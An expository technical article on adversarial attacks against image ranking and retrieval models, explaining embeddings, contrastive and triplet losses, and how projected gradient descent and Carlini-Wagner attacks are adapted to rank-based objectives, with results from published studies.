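# Gradient-based attacks on ranking and retrieval models: projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner with pair and triplet losses

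## How does a ranking model decide, and how do the two standard attacks work on a classifier?

A ranking model takes an input, such as a photograph of a shoe, and orders a collection of other items by their similarity to it. The input is called the query, the collection is the gallery, and the items in it are the candidates. Image search works this way, as do face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, and person re-identification, which finds the same pedestrian in footage from other cameras.

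Like other neural networks, ranking models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An attacker who can compute a model's gradients can often change which candidate ranks first by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers developed the two best-known attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes.

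### Embeddings, distances and thresholds

A ranking model uses a neural network $f$ to turn an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, called the embedding of $x$, which often has a few hundred numbers. Training arranges the embeddings so that inputs of the same class, such as two photographs of one person or two views of one shoe, are close together and inputs of different classes are far apart.

Comparing vectors lets a model handle classes that were absent from the training data. A classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on, whereas a face recognition system at a door has to compare people who enrolled after training ended. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) gives this as a main reason why practitioners prefer embeddings to class scores for retrieval.

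These networks usually finish by dividing the vector by its own length, which puts every embedding on the unit sphere. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, did this in a face recognition system at Google that describes each face with 128 numbers. On the sphere, Euclidean distance and the angle between two vectors carry the same information. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$,

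$$\|u-v\|_2^2 = \|u\|_2^2 + \|v\|_2^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2\cos\theta .$$

The squared distance is therefore 0 for vectors that point the same way, 2 for vectors at a right angle and 4 for opposite ones. Sorting candidates from smallest to largest distance gives the same order as sorting them from largest to smallest cosine.

Retrieval is then a nearest-neighbour search. The system embeds the whole gallery once, embeds each query as it arrives, and sorts the gallery by distance to the query. If the task calls for a class label, the system can take the label of the nearest item.

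Face verification compares two images, so it needs a threshold instead of a ranking. A pair counts as the same person if the squared distance falls below the threshold. Schroff and colleagues show a set of example pairs with varying pose and lighting in which a threshold of 1.1 classifies every pair correctly. Raising the threshold accepts more genuine pairs but also more impostors. They measure these effects with the validation rate, the share of same-person pairs under the threshold, and the false accept rate, the share of different-person pairs under it.

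No threshold suits every model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a robustness benchmark for face recognition, computed the best threshold for each of 15 face models on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face pairs. It was 1.159 for a FaceNet model and 1.432 for ArcFace, a later face model with a different training loss. By the formula above, these correspond to cosines of about 0.42 and 0.28. A pair at squared distance 1.3 would count as the same person under ArcFace but as two people under FaceNet.

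### Scoring a ranking

The usual measure of retrieval accuracy is R@1 (recall at one): the share of queries whose nearest neighbour has the right class. It is easy to compute and easy to understand, but it ignores everything below first place. Musgrave and colleagues propose mAP@R (mean average precision at R) as a fuller measure. For one query, let $R$ be the number of gallery items that share its class, and look only at the $R$ nearest candidates. Then

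$$\text{mAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i),$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of correct items among the first $i$ if the $i$-th item is correct, and 0 if it is wrong. The score for a model is the mean over all queries.

For a query with $R = 10$, the score is $1/10$, or 10%, if only the first of the ten nearest candidates is correct. If the first and the tenth are correct, it is $(1 + 2/10)/10$, or 12%. If the first and second are correct, it is 20%, and if all ten are, 100%. R@1 is 100% in all four cases, so an attack that pushes nine of ten correct items out of the top ten but leaves the first in place doesn't lower R@1.

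### The contrastive and triplet losses

The two classic ways of training an embedding network use losses over small groups of inputs. The contrastive loss works on pairs. With $d_p$ for the distance between two inputs of the same class and $d_n$ for the distance between two inputs of different classes, Musgrave and colleagues write it as

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\, d_p - m_{\text{pos}}) + \max(0,\, m_{\text{neg}} - d_n).$$

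The first term pulls same-class embeddings together until they are within $m_{\text{pos}}$, which many implementations set to 0. The second pushes different-class embeddings away from each other until they are at least $m_{\text{neg}}$ apart.

The triplet loss uses three inputs: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ of the same class, and a negative $n$ of a different class. Schroff and colleagues define it for one triplet as

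$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; \|f(a)-f(p)\|_2^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|_2^2 + m\big),$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.2 in their experiments. The loss is zero once the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative by at least the margin. Absolute distances don't matter here, only the difference between them, whereas the contrastive loss holds every pair to the same fixed thresholds.

An example shows how the triplet and contrastive losses differ. Suppose the anchor has a cosine of 0.8 with the positive and 0.75 with the negative, which gives squared distances of 0.4 and 0.5. The ranking is right because the positive is closer, but the triplet loss is $0.4 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1$ because the gap is smaller than the margin of 0.2. If the negative moves away to a cosine of 0.6, its squared distance becomes 0.8, and the loss and its gradient drop to zero. If the negative instead moves closer, to a cosine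 of 0.9, its squared distance becomes 0.2, the ranking is wrong, and the loss is 0.4. In the first configuration, the contrastive loss on unsquared distances with thresholds 0 and 1 is $0.632 + 0.293 = 0.925$. It stays above zero until the positive coincides with the anchor.

Most random triplets already satisfy the margin, so they contribute nothing to training. Schroff and colleagues therefore select "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin, like the negative in the first configuration.

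The contrastive and triplet losses compare better with newer losses than the literature suggests. Musgrave and colleagues retrained 14 set-ups with the same network and careful tuning. On CUB200, a set of bird photographs, the contrastive loss had the highest R@1, 68.1%, and the triplet loss reached 64.2%. On photographs of cars and of online products, both were a few points behind the best newer loss.

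### Measuring a change to an input

Attacks on classifiers add a small change $\delta$, called the perturbation, to an input $x$. Its size is commonly measured with one of two norms. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. A change of 0.3 to one pixel and 0.4 to another has l2 norm 0.5 and l-infinity norm 0.4. A limit on the l-infinity norm doesn't restrict how many pixels change, whereas every changed pixel adds to the l2 norm. Most papers scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so an l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to 8 levels on the original 0 to 255 scale.

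Neither norm models human vision accurately. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and use the norms because the earlier work they compare against used them.

Both standard attacks assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient of any loss with respect to the input. An attacker without this access has to run the attack on a substitute model and hope the resulting inputs also fool the target.

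### Projected gradient descent

PGD fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it. For a classifier with loss $L$ and an input $x$ of true class $y$, the problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

The loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. No formula solves this for a neural network, so the attack climbs in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves the image a distance $\alpha$ uphill, and, if that has taken the image outside the budget, returns it to the nearest allowed point. (The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss.)

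Stepping along the raw gradient works badly, because the gradient at a clean image is typically tiny. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, set out the usual remedy, which is to fix the length of the step and take from the gradient only the direction. Among all steps $v$ with $\|v\| \le \alpha$, the attacker picks the one that maximises $v \cdot g$, and the answer depends on the norm. For l-infinity every pixel moves by the full $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and the projection clips each pixel's change separately:

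$$\delta \leftarrow \min\big(\varepsilon,\, \max(-\varepsilon,\; \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g))\big).$$

For l2 the step is the gradient divided by its own length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it has become too long:

$$\delta' = \delta + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta'}{\max(\varepsilon,\, \|\delta'\|_2)}.$$

For an image of two pixels with gradient $(0.03, -0.04)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the l-infinity step is $(0.1, -0.1)$ and the l2 step is $(0.06, -0.08)$. If the accumulated change were $(0.6, -0.8)$ and the budget were 0.5, the l-infinity projection would give $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the l2 projection would give $(0.3, -0.4)$. In both cases, the attack also clips the image to keep its pixel values valid.

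Earlier attacks include the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single l-infinity step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave projected gradient descent its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their version starts from a random point inside the budget and may be repeated from several such points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used steps of 2 within a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. A network they had trained on attacked images classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 50.0% after a seven-step attack and 45.8% after a twenty-step attack. When they computed the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy and applied it to the original network, accuracy was 64.2%, which gives a rough idea of how much white-box access helps the attacker.

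They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses were similar, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, which proved too optimistic. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the probability of the true class rounds to 1 and the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero, which gives the attack no direction to move in. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient vanished at almost every pixel. Dividing all class scores by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, made the same attack far more effective.

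### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner start from the opposite end. They fix the outcome, namely that the classifier should assign the input to a chosen wrong class $t$, and look for the smallest change that brings it about. Written directly, this is a minimisation with a constraint that gradient methods handle poorly, since a class label jumps from one value to another. They replace the constraint with a penalty $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and then minimise

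$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where the constant $c$ sets how much success weighs against size. (This $f$ is their notation for the penalty and has nothing to do with the embedding network.)

Much depends on the choice of penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared seven and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the most common suggestion until then, did badly. Its gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial one, so a $c$ large enough to get the search moving is far too large by the end, when the search ought to be trimming the perturbation. The penalty they settled on uses the logits, the raw class scores $Z_i$ that the network computes before turning them into probabilities:

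$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\big).$$

The Carlini-Wagner penalty measures the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the target class's score. If the target scores 2 and the best other class scores 5, the penalty is 3. Once the target leads, the gap is negative, and the confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far below zero the penalty can fall. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty stops at zero as soon as the target ties the best other class, and the optimization then works on shrinking $\delta$. With $\kappa = 4$, the penalty keeps falling until the target leads by 4 points. Such high-confidence examples have larger perturbations but are more likely to fool other models as well.

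Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step upsets optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, and clipping inside the objective can leave the search stuck on a flat spot where the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner get rid of the constraint by a change of variable,

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big),$$

and optimise over $w$, which can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the image is always valid.

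The best choice of $c$ is usually the smallest value that works. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely produced a successful attack, while values above 1 always did but changed the image more than necessary. The attack searches for the smallest working value by binary search, lowering $c$ after a success and raising it after a failure. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser in each, or 200,000 gradient steps for each image and target class. Their attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

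In later papers, "CW" can mean either the full Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, or just its score-gap penalty, optimised with PGD under a fixed budget. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, use "CW" in the second sense.

### Fixed budget or smallest change

PGD is a fixed-budget attack and Carlini-Wagner a minimum-perturbation attack, so researchers score them differently. For PGD they report the success rate at $\varepsilon$, or its complement, the accuracy that remains. For Carlini-Wagner they report the mean or median size of the changes it found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, point out that these figures are not directly comparable, though they are closely related. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five images have l2 norms 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4. The median is 1.5, and the success rate is 40% at a budget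 of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2. The list of smallest changes therefore gives the success rate at every budget, whereas a single success rate gives little information about the rates at other budgets.

A fixed-budget attack can produce the same list if it is rerun to find the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which it succeeds, as Yang and colleagues do for face models. This loses little quality. Cinà and colleagues gave each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and scored it out of 100 against the best result any of their attacks had found. For l2 on CIFAR-10, a self-tuning version of PGD with such a search scored 92.9, level with the best attack designed to find the smallest changes. The l-infinity versions of Carlini-Wagner in two software libraries scored 62.5, although the 2,000-pass cap puts the method at a disadvantage because it was built for many thousands of steps.

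Both kinds of attack can overestimate a model's robustness because they can miss small perturbations that would fool it. The size of the smallest perturbation an attack finds is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum, and the accuracy left after a fixed-budget attack is an upper limit on the accuracy a perfect attacker would leave.

AutoAttack has largely replaced the two original attacks as the standard test for classifiers. Croce and Hein built it by combining two self-tuning versions of PGD with a minimum-perturbation attack and a black-box attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as widely accepted, though the minimum-perturbation ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) match or beat it on most of the defences they tested. The gradient steps and projections work on any differentiable network, but cross-entropy and the score gap both require a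 list of classes, so PGD and Carlini-Wagner need a new objective before they can be used on a ranking model.

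## Why does an attack built for a classifier not carry over unchanged?

Many embedding networks start out as classifiers. Engineers might, for example, train a network to recognise several hundred people, remove its last layer, and use the remaining layers to embed photographs of people not in the training set. An attacker could put the last layer back, run PGD against its class scores, and hope that the embedding moves far enough to disrupt the ranking.

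Attacking the class scores works to a degree. *Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) tested this on Market-1501, a set of pedestrian photographs from six cameras on a university campus. The model's R@1 was 88.6% on clean queries. With an l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, an iterated attack on the class scores cut R@1 to 28.1%. An attack that ignored the classes and pushed the query's embedding towards the opposite side of the sphere cut it to 11.0%. At a budget of 16, these fell to 10.9% and 0.7%.

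### Where ranking differs from classification

The 750 people in the Market-1501 test set are not among the 751 in the training set, so the class scores of a test image measure how much the person resembles each of the people in the training set. A class attack lowers the highest of these scores, which pushes the embedding away from the most similar training person. Zheng and colleagues argue that this direction is a poor guide to where the person's own photographs lie. Their control experiment on CIFAR-10, where training and test classes are the same, supports this, because the embedding attack had no clear advantage there. At a budget of 8, it reduced accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 4.7% for the attack on the top class and 0.1% for an attack that raises the score of the least likely class.

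On a stronger re-identification model, iterating the class attack was worse than not iterating it. At a budget of 16, R@1 was 73.0% after 20 small steps and 37.1% after a single large one. Small steps normally optimise an objective better, so this suggests that the class objective was the wrong one. (Part of the gap may have a duller cause, since a single step moves almost every pixel by the full 16 and so adds more noise overall.)

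Once training ends, a classifier's output depends only on its input. *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2019) points out that a ranking also depends on the gallery. Suppose an attack increases a query's distance from the right item from 0.3 to 0.8, while the nearest wrong item is 0.9 away. The right item still ranks first, so the attack fails. If the operator then adds a photograph of a third person that lies 0.7 from the altered query, the same perturbation succeeds.

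Success is also a matter of degree in retrieval, because a user sees a page of results rather than a single label that is right or wrong. The least-likely-class attack on Market-1501 brought R@1 down to 4.9% at a budget of 16, but 14.3% of queries still had a correct match in the top ten. Ding and colleagues conclude that an attack should disorder the whole list. An attack cannot do this by following the gradient of the rank itself, because rank is a whole number that stays constant or jumps as the embedding moves. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) replace the rank with a set of inequalities, each of which requires one candidate to be closer to the query than another, and run PGD on the total violation.

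The attacker may also be able to choose which image to alter. In examples from Zhou and colleagues, a seller alters a product photograph to raise its rank, or a competitor's photograph to lower it, while an advertising company intercepts and alters the query image. The altered product photograph has to move in rank as intended for many queries, most of them unknown in advance. The altered query has to work only once, but the user may notice the attack if a search for a lamp returns toasters, so Zhou and colleagues add a term that keeps the other relevant results near the top.

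Finally, the training losses involve more than one input. The cross-entropy of an image depends on that image, its label and the network, but the triplet loss also depends on two other images, and its average over a batch changes when any image in the batch changes. Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, call this the main difference between classification and metric learning. An attacker must choose the other images before trying to increase the loss of one image, and with an easy negative the triplet loss may have no gradient. A literal version of adversarial training would perturb every image in the data set at once. Panum and colleagues reject that as impractical and perturb one member of each pair or triplet.

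### Attacking the distance

*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacks the distance used for ranking instead of the training loss. The paper's reason is that if two photographs of one person have embeddings that lie close together near a class boundary, a class attack can push both across it in the same direction. Both then have the wrong class, but they are as close to each other as before, so a search with one still finds the other.

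Their attack takes a query $q$ and a gallery image $x$ of the same person and looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(q) - f(x+\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

Reversing the sign gives a targeted attack, which pulls a photograph of a different person towards the query. The method works with any differentiable distance. Bai and colleagues altered the gallery images and left the queries clean, with a budget of 5 on the 0-to-255 scale. They compared a single step of size 5, about six steps of size 1, and the same small steps with momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. Three of their four models were trained with cross-entropy on the training identities, and the fourth with the triplet loss.

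The table gives their white-box results on Market-1501 as mean average precision (mAP) percentages. mAP resembles mAP@R but continues down the ranking to the last correct item.

| Model and training loss | Clean | One step | Iterated | Iterated with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 77.5 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| ResNeXt-50, cross-entropy | 78.2 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | 79.1 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
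| ResNet-50, triplet | 67.9 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The iterated attack on the first model's class scores lowered its mAP only to 52.9%. The distance attack lowered it to 0.4% and raised the mean distance between a query and its correct matches from 0.80 to 1.42.

Momentum helps when the attacker does not have the target model. Images that Bai and colleagues computed on the first model and tested on the other three left an mAP of 24% to 29% without momentum and 21% to 26% with it. The attack is also weaker when it targets a different distance from the one the system ranks by. They tested this with the Euclidean distance and a Mahalanobis distance, $(u-v)^\top M (u-v)$, in which a learned matrix $M$ weights and combines the embedding dimensions. Attacking the Euclidean distance did less damage when the system ranked by the Mahalanobis distance than when it ranked by the Euclidean distance, and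 the reverse mismatch also weakened the attack.

The result also holds when the attacker alters the query. In *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020) reran the iterated attack on the queries with the same budget and 15 steps. On Market-1501, the mAP of a model trained with cross-entropy fell from 76.0% to 3.2% under Euclidean distance and from 77.5% to 0.2% under cosine distance. A triplet-trained model fell to 0.25% and 0.05%, respectively.

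The gap between class attacks and distance attacks varies considerably between networks. In *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) looked for one perturbation that spoils a search of landmark photographs for any query. As a baseline, they clustered the embeddings of a separate photo collection, trained a classifier to predict the cluster, and attacked it using the score gap that Carlini and Wagner introduced. On a ResNet-101 network, this baseline cut the retrieval measures by 23.8% on average, while a triplet objective cut them by 66.7%. On VGG-16, an older network, the baseline came much closer, with a cut of 57.6% against 62.6%.

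A mismatch between classes and embeddings is unlikely to fully explain the ResNet gap, because the clusters came from the model's own embeddings. A likelier explanation is that Li and colleagues added a trained layer between the embedding and the label. An attack can cross that layer's boundaries without changing which gallery items are nearest.

### Nearest-neighbour search as a classifier

The trained layer is unnecessary if the gallery has labels, because the distances can supply the class scores. Let $G_k$ be the gallery items of class $k$, and define the score of class $k$ as minus the distance to its nearest member:

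$$S_k(x) = -\min_{g \in G_k} \|f(x) - f(g)\|_2 .$$

The class with the highest score is the class of the nearest item. With the gallery fixed, $S$ is an ordinary classifier, and its accuracy is exactly R@1. Panum and colleagues define attacks on embedding models in this way, as the smallest change that alters the label of the nearest reference item. For a query of true class $y$, the gap between the right score and the best wrong one is

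$$S_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} S_k(x) = \|f(x)-f(n)\|_2 - \|f(x)-f(p)\|_2 ,$$

where $p$ is the nearest gallery item of class $y$ and $n$ is the nearest item of any other class. This is the comparison inside the triplet loss, with the query as anchor and no margin. If the nearest positive is 0.6 away and the nearest negative 0.8, the gap is 0.2 and the query gets the right label. An attack that changes these distances to 0.75 and 0.70 makes the gap −0.05, and the label is wrong. Any attack that needs only class scores can run on $S$, including a rebuilt Carlini-Wagner attack.

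The resemblance is closer still when each class has one item and the embeddings have unit length. If the score is minus the squared distance, it then equals $2\,f(x)\cdot f(g_k) - 2$. This is a linear layer, the usual last layer of a classifier, with the doubled gallery embeddings as weights and the same bias for every class. Enrolling a new person in a face recognition system adds a row of weights. The connection also exists in training. The survey *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022) describes how the softmax loss, the usual cross-entropy loss of classifiers, leads to a triplet condition on inner products.

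The reduction shows that some claims in this literature are too strong. A labelled gallery creates a class boundary, made up of the points equally far from the nearest items of two classes. Ding and colleagues write that re-identification has no class boundary in the feature space, but this is true only in the sense that boundaries between the training classes don't matter at test time. Zhou and colleagues call classification attacks incompatible with ranking, although their own method keeps PGD's steps and projection and changes only the objective.

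### What the reduction leaves out

The classifier $S$ is specific to one gallery. Its weights change if the operator adds or removes items after the attacker has finished, and an attacker who cannot see the gallery does not know the weights. In practice, the attacker has to guess them from other photographs or use an objective that needs no gallery, like the opposite-direction attack of Zheng and colleagues.

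A standard attack on a classifier has no equivalent to altering a stored item. The gallery embeddings act as the weights of $S$, so a seller who changes a product photograph edits the model and affects every query whose embedding falls near the photograph's.

Like R@1, the score gap $S$ concerns only the top-ranked item, so an attack on $S$ succeeds as soon as one wrong item overtakes the nearest match, even if all the correct items follow directly behind it. To push all the correct items down the ranking, the attacker has to sum over many such comparisons, as Zhou and colleagues do. If the gallery has no labels, the attacker can treat every item as its own class, but then an attack may count as successful when it only replaces one photograph of a person with another of the same person.

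The minimum over $G_k$ causes a smaller difficulty. When a class has several members, the nearest one can change between steps, and the gradient then abruptly changes direction. *SoftTriple Loss* (2019) handles the same problem in training, where each class has several centres, by replacing the hard choice of the nearest centre with a smooth weighted average.

The loss mostly stops depending on other inputs at attack time. The gallery embeddings are constant while the attacker perturbs a query, so the loss is a function of one image, as it is for a classifier. The dependence returns in adversarial training, where the network and all its embeddings change from batch to batch.

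### Are the vulnerabilities different in kind?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further than the earlier authors, concluding in *Beyond Decision Boundaries* that embedding systems have fundamentally different vulnerabilities from classifiers. They reached this conclusion after training a network to produce perturbations that cut the accuracy of a system for comparing handwritten ballot marks from 95.4% to 38.6%. But that system is itself a two-class classifier, because it converts the cosine similarity of two images into a probability and compares this with a threshold to choose between "same hand" and "different hand". The main term of the attack loss lowers the similarity of matching pairs and raises that of non-matching pairs, which amounts to lowering the score of the right answer.

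The attack by Zhao and colleagues outperformed a version of PGD that uses an image-generating model to keep its results natural-looking, an attack that estimates gradients from the system's outputs, and an attack transferred from a substitute model. They did not run plain PGD on the similarity score or attack a conventional classifier with the same network and images. Their results are therefore good evidence that these verification systems are fragile, but they can't show that a classifier would have been fragile in a different way.

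Panum and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that embedding models are about as vulnerable as other deep networks. On the CUB200 bird photographs, a five-step PGD attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale) cut the R@1 of a triplet-trained model from 59.3% to 4.0%. That resembles what PGD does to undefended classifiers, though a fair test would train both kinds of model on the same images and attack each through its own score gap at the same budget. Of the experiments here, the CIFAR-10 one by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to such a test. In it, the class attacks and the embedding attack did similar damage to top-1 accuracy once the budget reached 8. This result fits the reduction better than the claim of Zhao and colleagues. Class attacks do badly on ranking models mainly because they target the wrong scores.

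## What should the attacker's loss measure?

The score gap of the nearest-neighbour classifier fits one goal, putting a wrong item first. An attacker who wants to move a particular item up or down the ranking needs a different loss. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of their 2020 paper, starts with the obvious candidate, the item's rank.

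### From a rank to a sum of hinges

Write $d(q,c) = \|f(q)-f(c)\|_2$ for the distance between two embeddings of unit length. The rank of a candidate $c$ for a query $q$ in a gallery $X$ is one more than the number of items closer to the query:

$$\text{Rank}_X(q,c) = 1 + \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[d(q,x) < d(q,c)\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the rank has no useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace each term with a hinge, $[d(q,c)-d(q,x)]_+$, where $[u]_+ = \max(0,u)$. The hinge is zero if $c$ is closer to the query than $x$ is. Otherwise it equals how much farther $c$ is from the query than $x$ is, and it has a gradient.

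The attacker can alter the candidate or the query, and can try to raise or lower the candidate's rank. With a tilde for the altered image, the four losses, all of which the attacker minimises, are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{CA+}} &= \sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{x \in X} \big[d(q,\tilde c) - d(q,x)\big]_+ , &
L_{\text{CA-}} &= \sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{x \in X} \big[d(q,x) - d(q,\tilde c)\big]_+ , \\
L_{\text{QA+}} &= \sum_{c \in C}\sum_{x \in X} \big[d(\tilde q,c) - d(\tilde q,x)\big]_+ , &
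L_{\text{QA-}} &= \sum_{c \in C}\sum_{x \in X} \big[d(\tilde q,x) - d(\tilde q,c)\big]_+ .
\end{aligned}
$$

CA stands for candidate attack and QA for query attack. A plus means the attack raises a candidate's rank, and a minus means it lowers it. $Q$ is the set of queries for which the attacker wants to move one candidate, and $C$ is the set of candidates to move for one query. In the simplest case, the set contains a single query or a single candidate.

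Unlike the triplet loss used in training, these hinges have no margin, so an inequality stops contributing as soon as it holds, even narrowly. If the altered image has to survive compression or a few new gallery items, the attacker should add a positive margin, which would work like the confidence parameter $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The sum can also fall while the rank gets worse, because it measures the total shortfall. Suppose an attacker alters a query to raise a candidate that ranks second. The first-place item is closer to the query than the candidate by 0.30, and nine other items are just behind the candidate. One step cuts the 0.30 gap to 0.10 but lets each of the nine others get ahead of the candidate by 0.01. The loss falls from 0.30 to 0.19, but the candidate drops to eleventh place.

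### Altering the candidate or the query

The candidate and query losses have similar forms but different gradients. Altering a candidate changes its distance to the query but not the distances $d(q,x)$ of the other items. For a single query, the gradient of $L_{\text{CA+}}$ is therefore $n\,\nabla d(q,\tilde c)$, where $n$ is the number of items still ahead. PGD discards the length of the gradient, so it takes the same steps as an attack that minimises the distance between the candidate and the query, and the other gallery items only determine when it stops. Bai and colleagues optimise exactly this distance, so their pull and push attacks are single-query candidate attacks without the stopping rule.

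Altering the query changes every distance at once. For one violated inequality in $L_{\text{QA+}}$, the gradient with respect to the query's embedding is

$$\frac{f(\tilde q)-f(c)}{d(\tilde q,c)} - \frac{f(\tilde q)-f(x)}{d(\tilde q,x)} .$$

A step against this gradient moves the query towards the chosen candidate $c$ and away from the rival $x$. Because the query attack uses the rivals' embeddings at every step, the attacker needs the gallery or a good sample of it.

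Zhou and colleagues score all four attacks by rank percentile, the candidate's rank divided by the gallery size. For the raising attacks, they draw the candidate or query at random, so the starting value is about 50%. For the lowering attacks, they start from pairs in the top 1%, because an attacker has little reason to demote an item that nobody sees. The table gives their results for one query or one candidate after 32 PGD steps. CUB is the set of bird photographs, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing.

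| Attack | Percentile before | CUB, budget 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST, budget 77/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a candidate by altering it (CA+) | about 50 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Lower a candidate by altering it (CA−) | near 0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Raise a candidate by altering the query (QA+) | about 50 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Lower a candidate by altering the query (QA−) | near 0 | 99.9 | 94.2 |

The Fashion-MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so in the first row a candidate rose from about 5,000th place to about 100th. On CUB, the attacker can move almost any item to either end of the list.

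The two columns use very different budgets. A change of 77/255 is 30% of the pixel range and easy to see. At 8/255, the Fashion-MNIST candidate rose only to 31.7% or fell only to 12.7%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the harder data and partly to input size. A CUB image has 150,528 input values, compared with 784 for a Fashion-MNIST image, and small changes to many values add up.

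In the 2020 paper, which used a slightly different network on Fashion-MNIST, the effect grew with the budget. At l-infinity budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, the raising attack on a candidate reached percentiles of 36.6, 19.7, 3.7 and 1.3, and the lowering attack reached 5.6, 15.5, 87.2 and 100. The lowering attack's percentile probably jumps between 0.03 and 0.1 because the candidate first has to leave its own class, one of ten, and then a little more distance puts it behind most of the gallery.

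### Keeping the rest of the results in place

With the term that keeps an altered query's other relevant results near the top, the loss of Zhou and colleagues becomes

$$L = L_{\text{QA}\pm}(\tilde q, C) + \xi\, L_{\text{QA+}}(\tilde q, C_{\text{SP}}),$$

where $C_{\text{SP}}$ contains the five candidates that rank highest for the clean query, leaving out the ones under attack. The added term is itself a raising attack on these five. The 2020 paper used a fixed weight $\xi$ and measured its effect on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and one chosen candidate. In each pair of columns, the first number is the percentile of the chosen candidate and the second is the mean percentile of the five preserved ones.

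| $\xi$ | Raised candidate (from 50) | Preserved five | Lowered candidate (from 0.5) | Preserved five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 55.5 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 37.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The added term weakens the lowering attack most because, by the triangle inequality, the distances from the query to two candidates can't differ by more than the distance between the candidates. If the item to be demoted is 0.1 from an item that has to stay at the top, no query can be more than 0.1 further from the first item than from the second.

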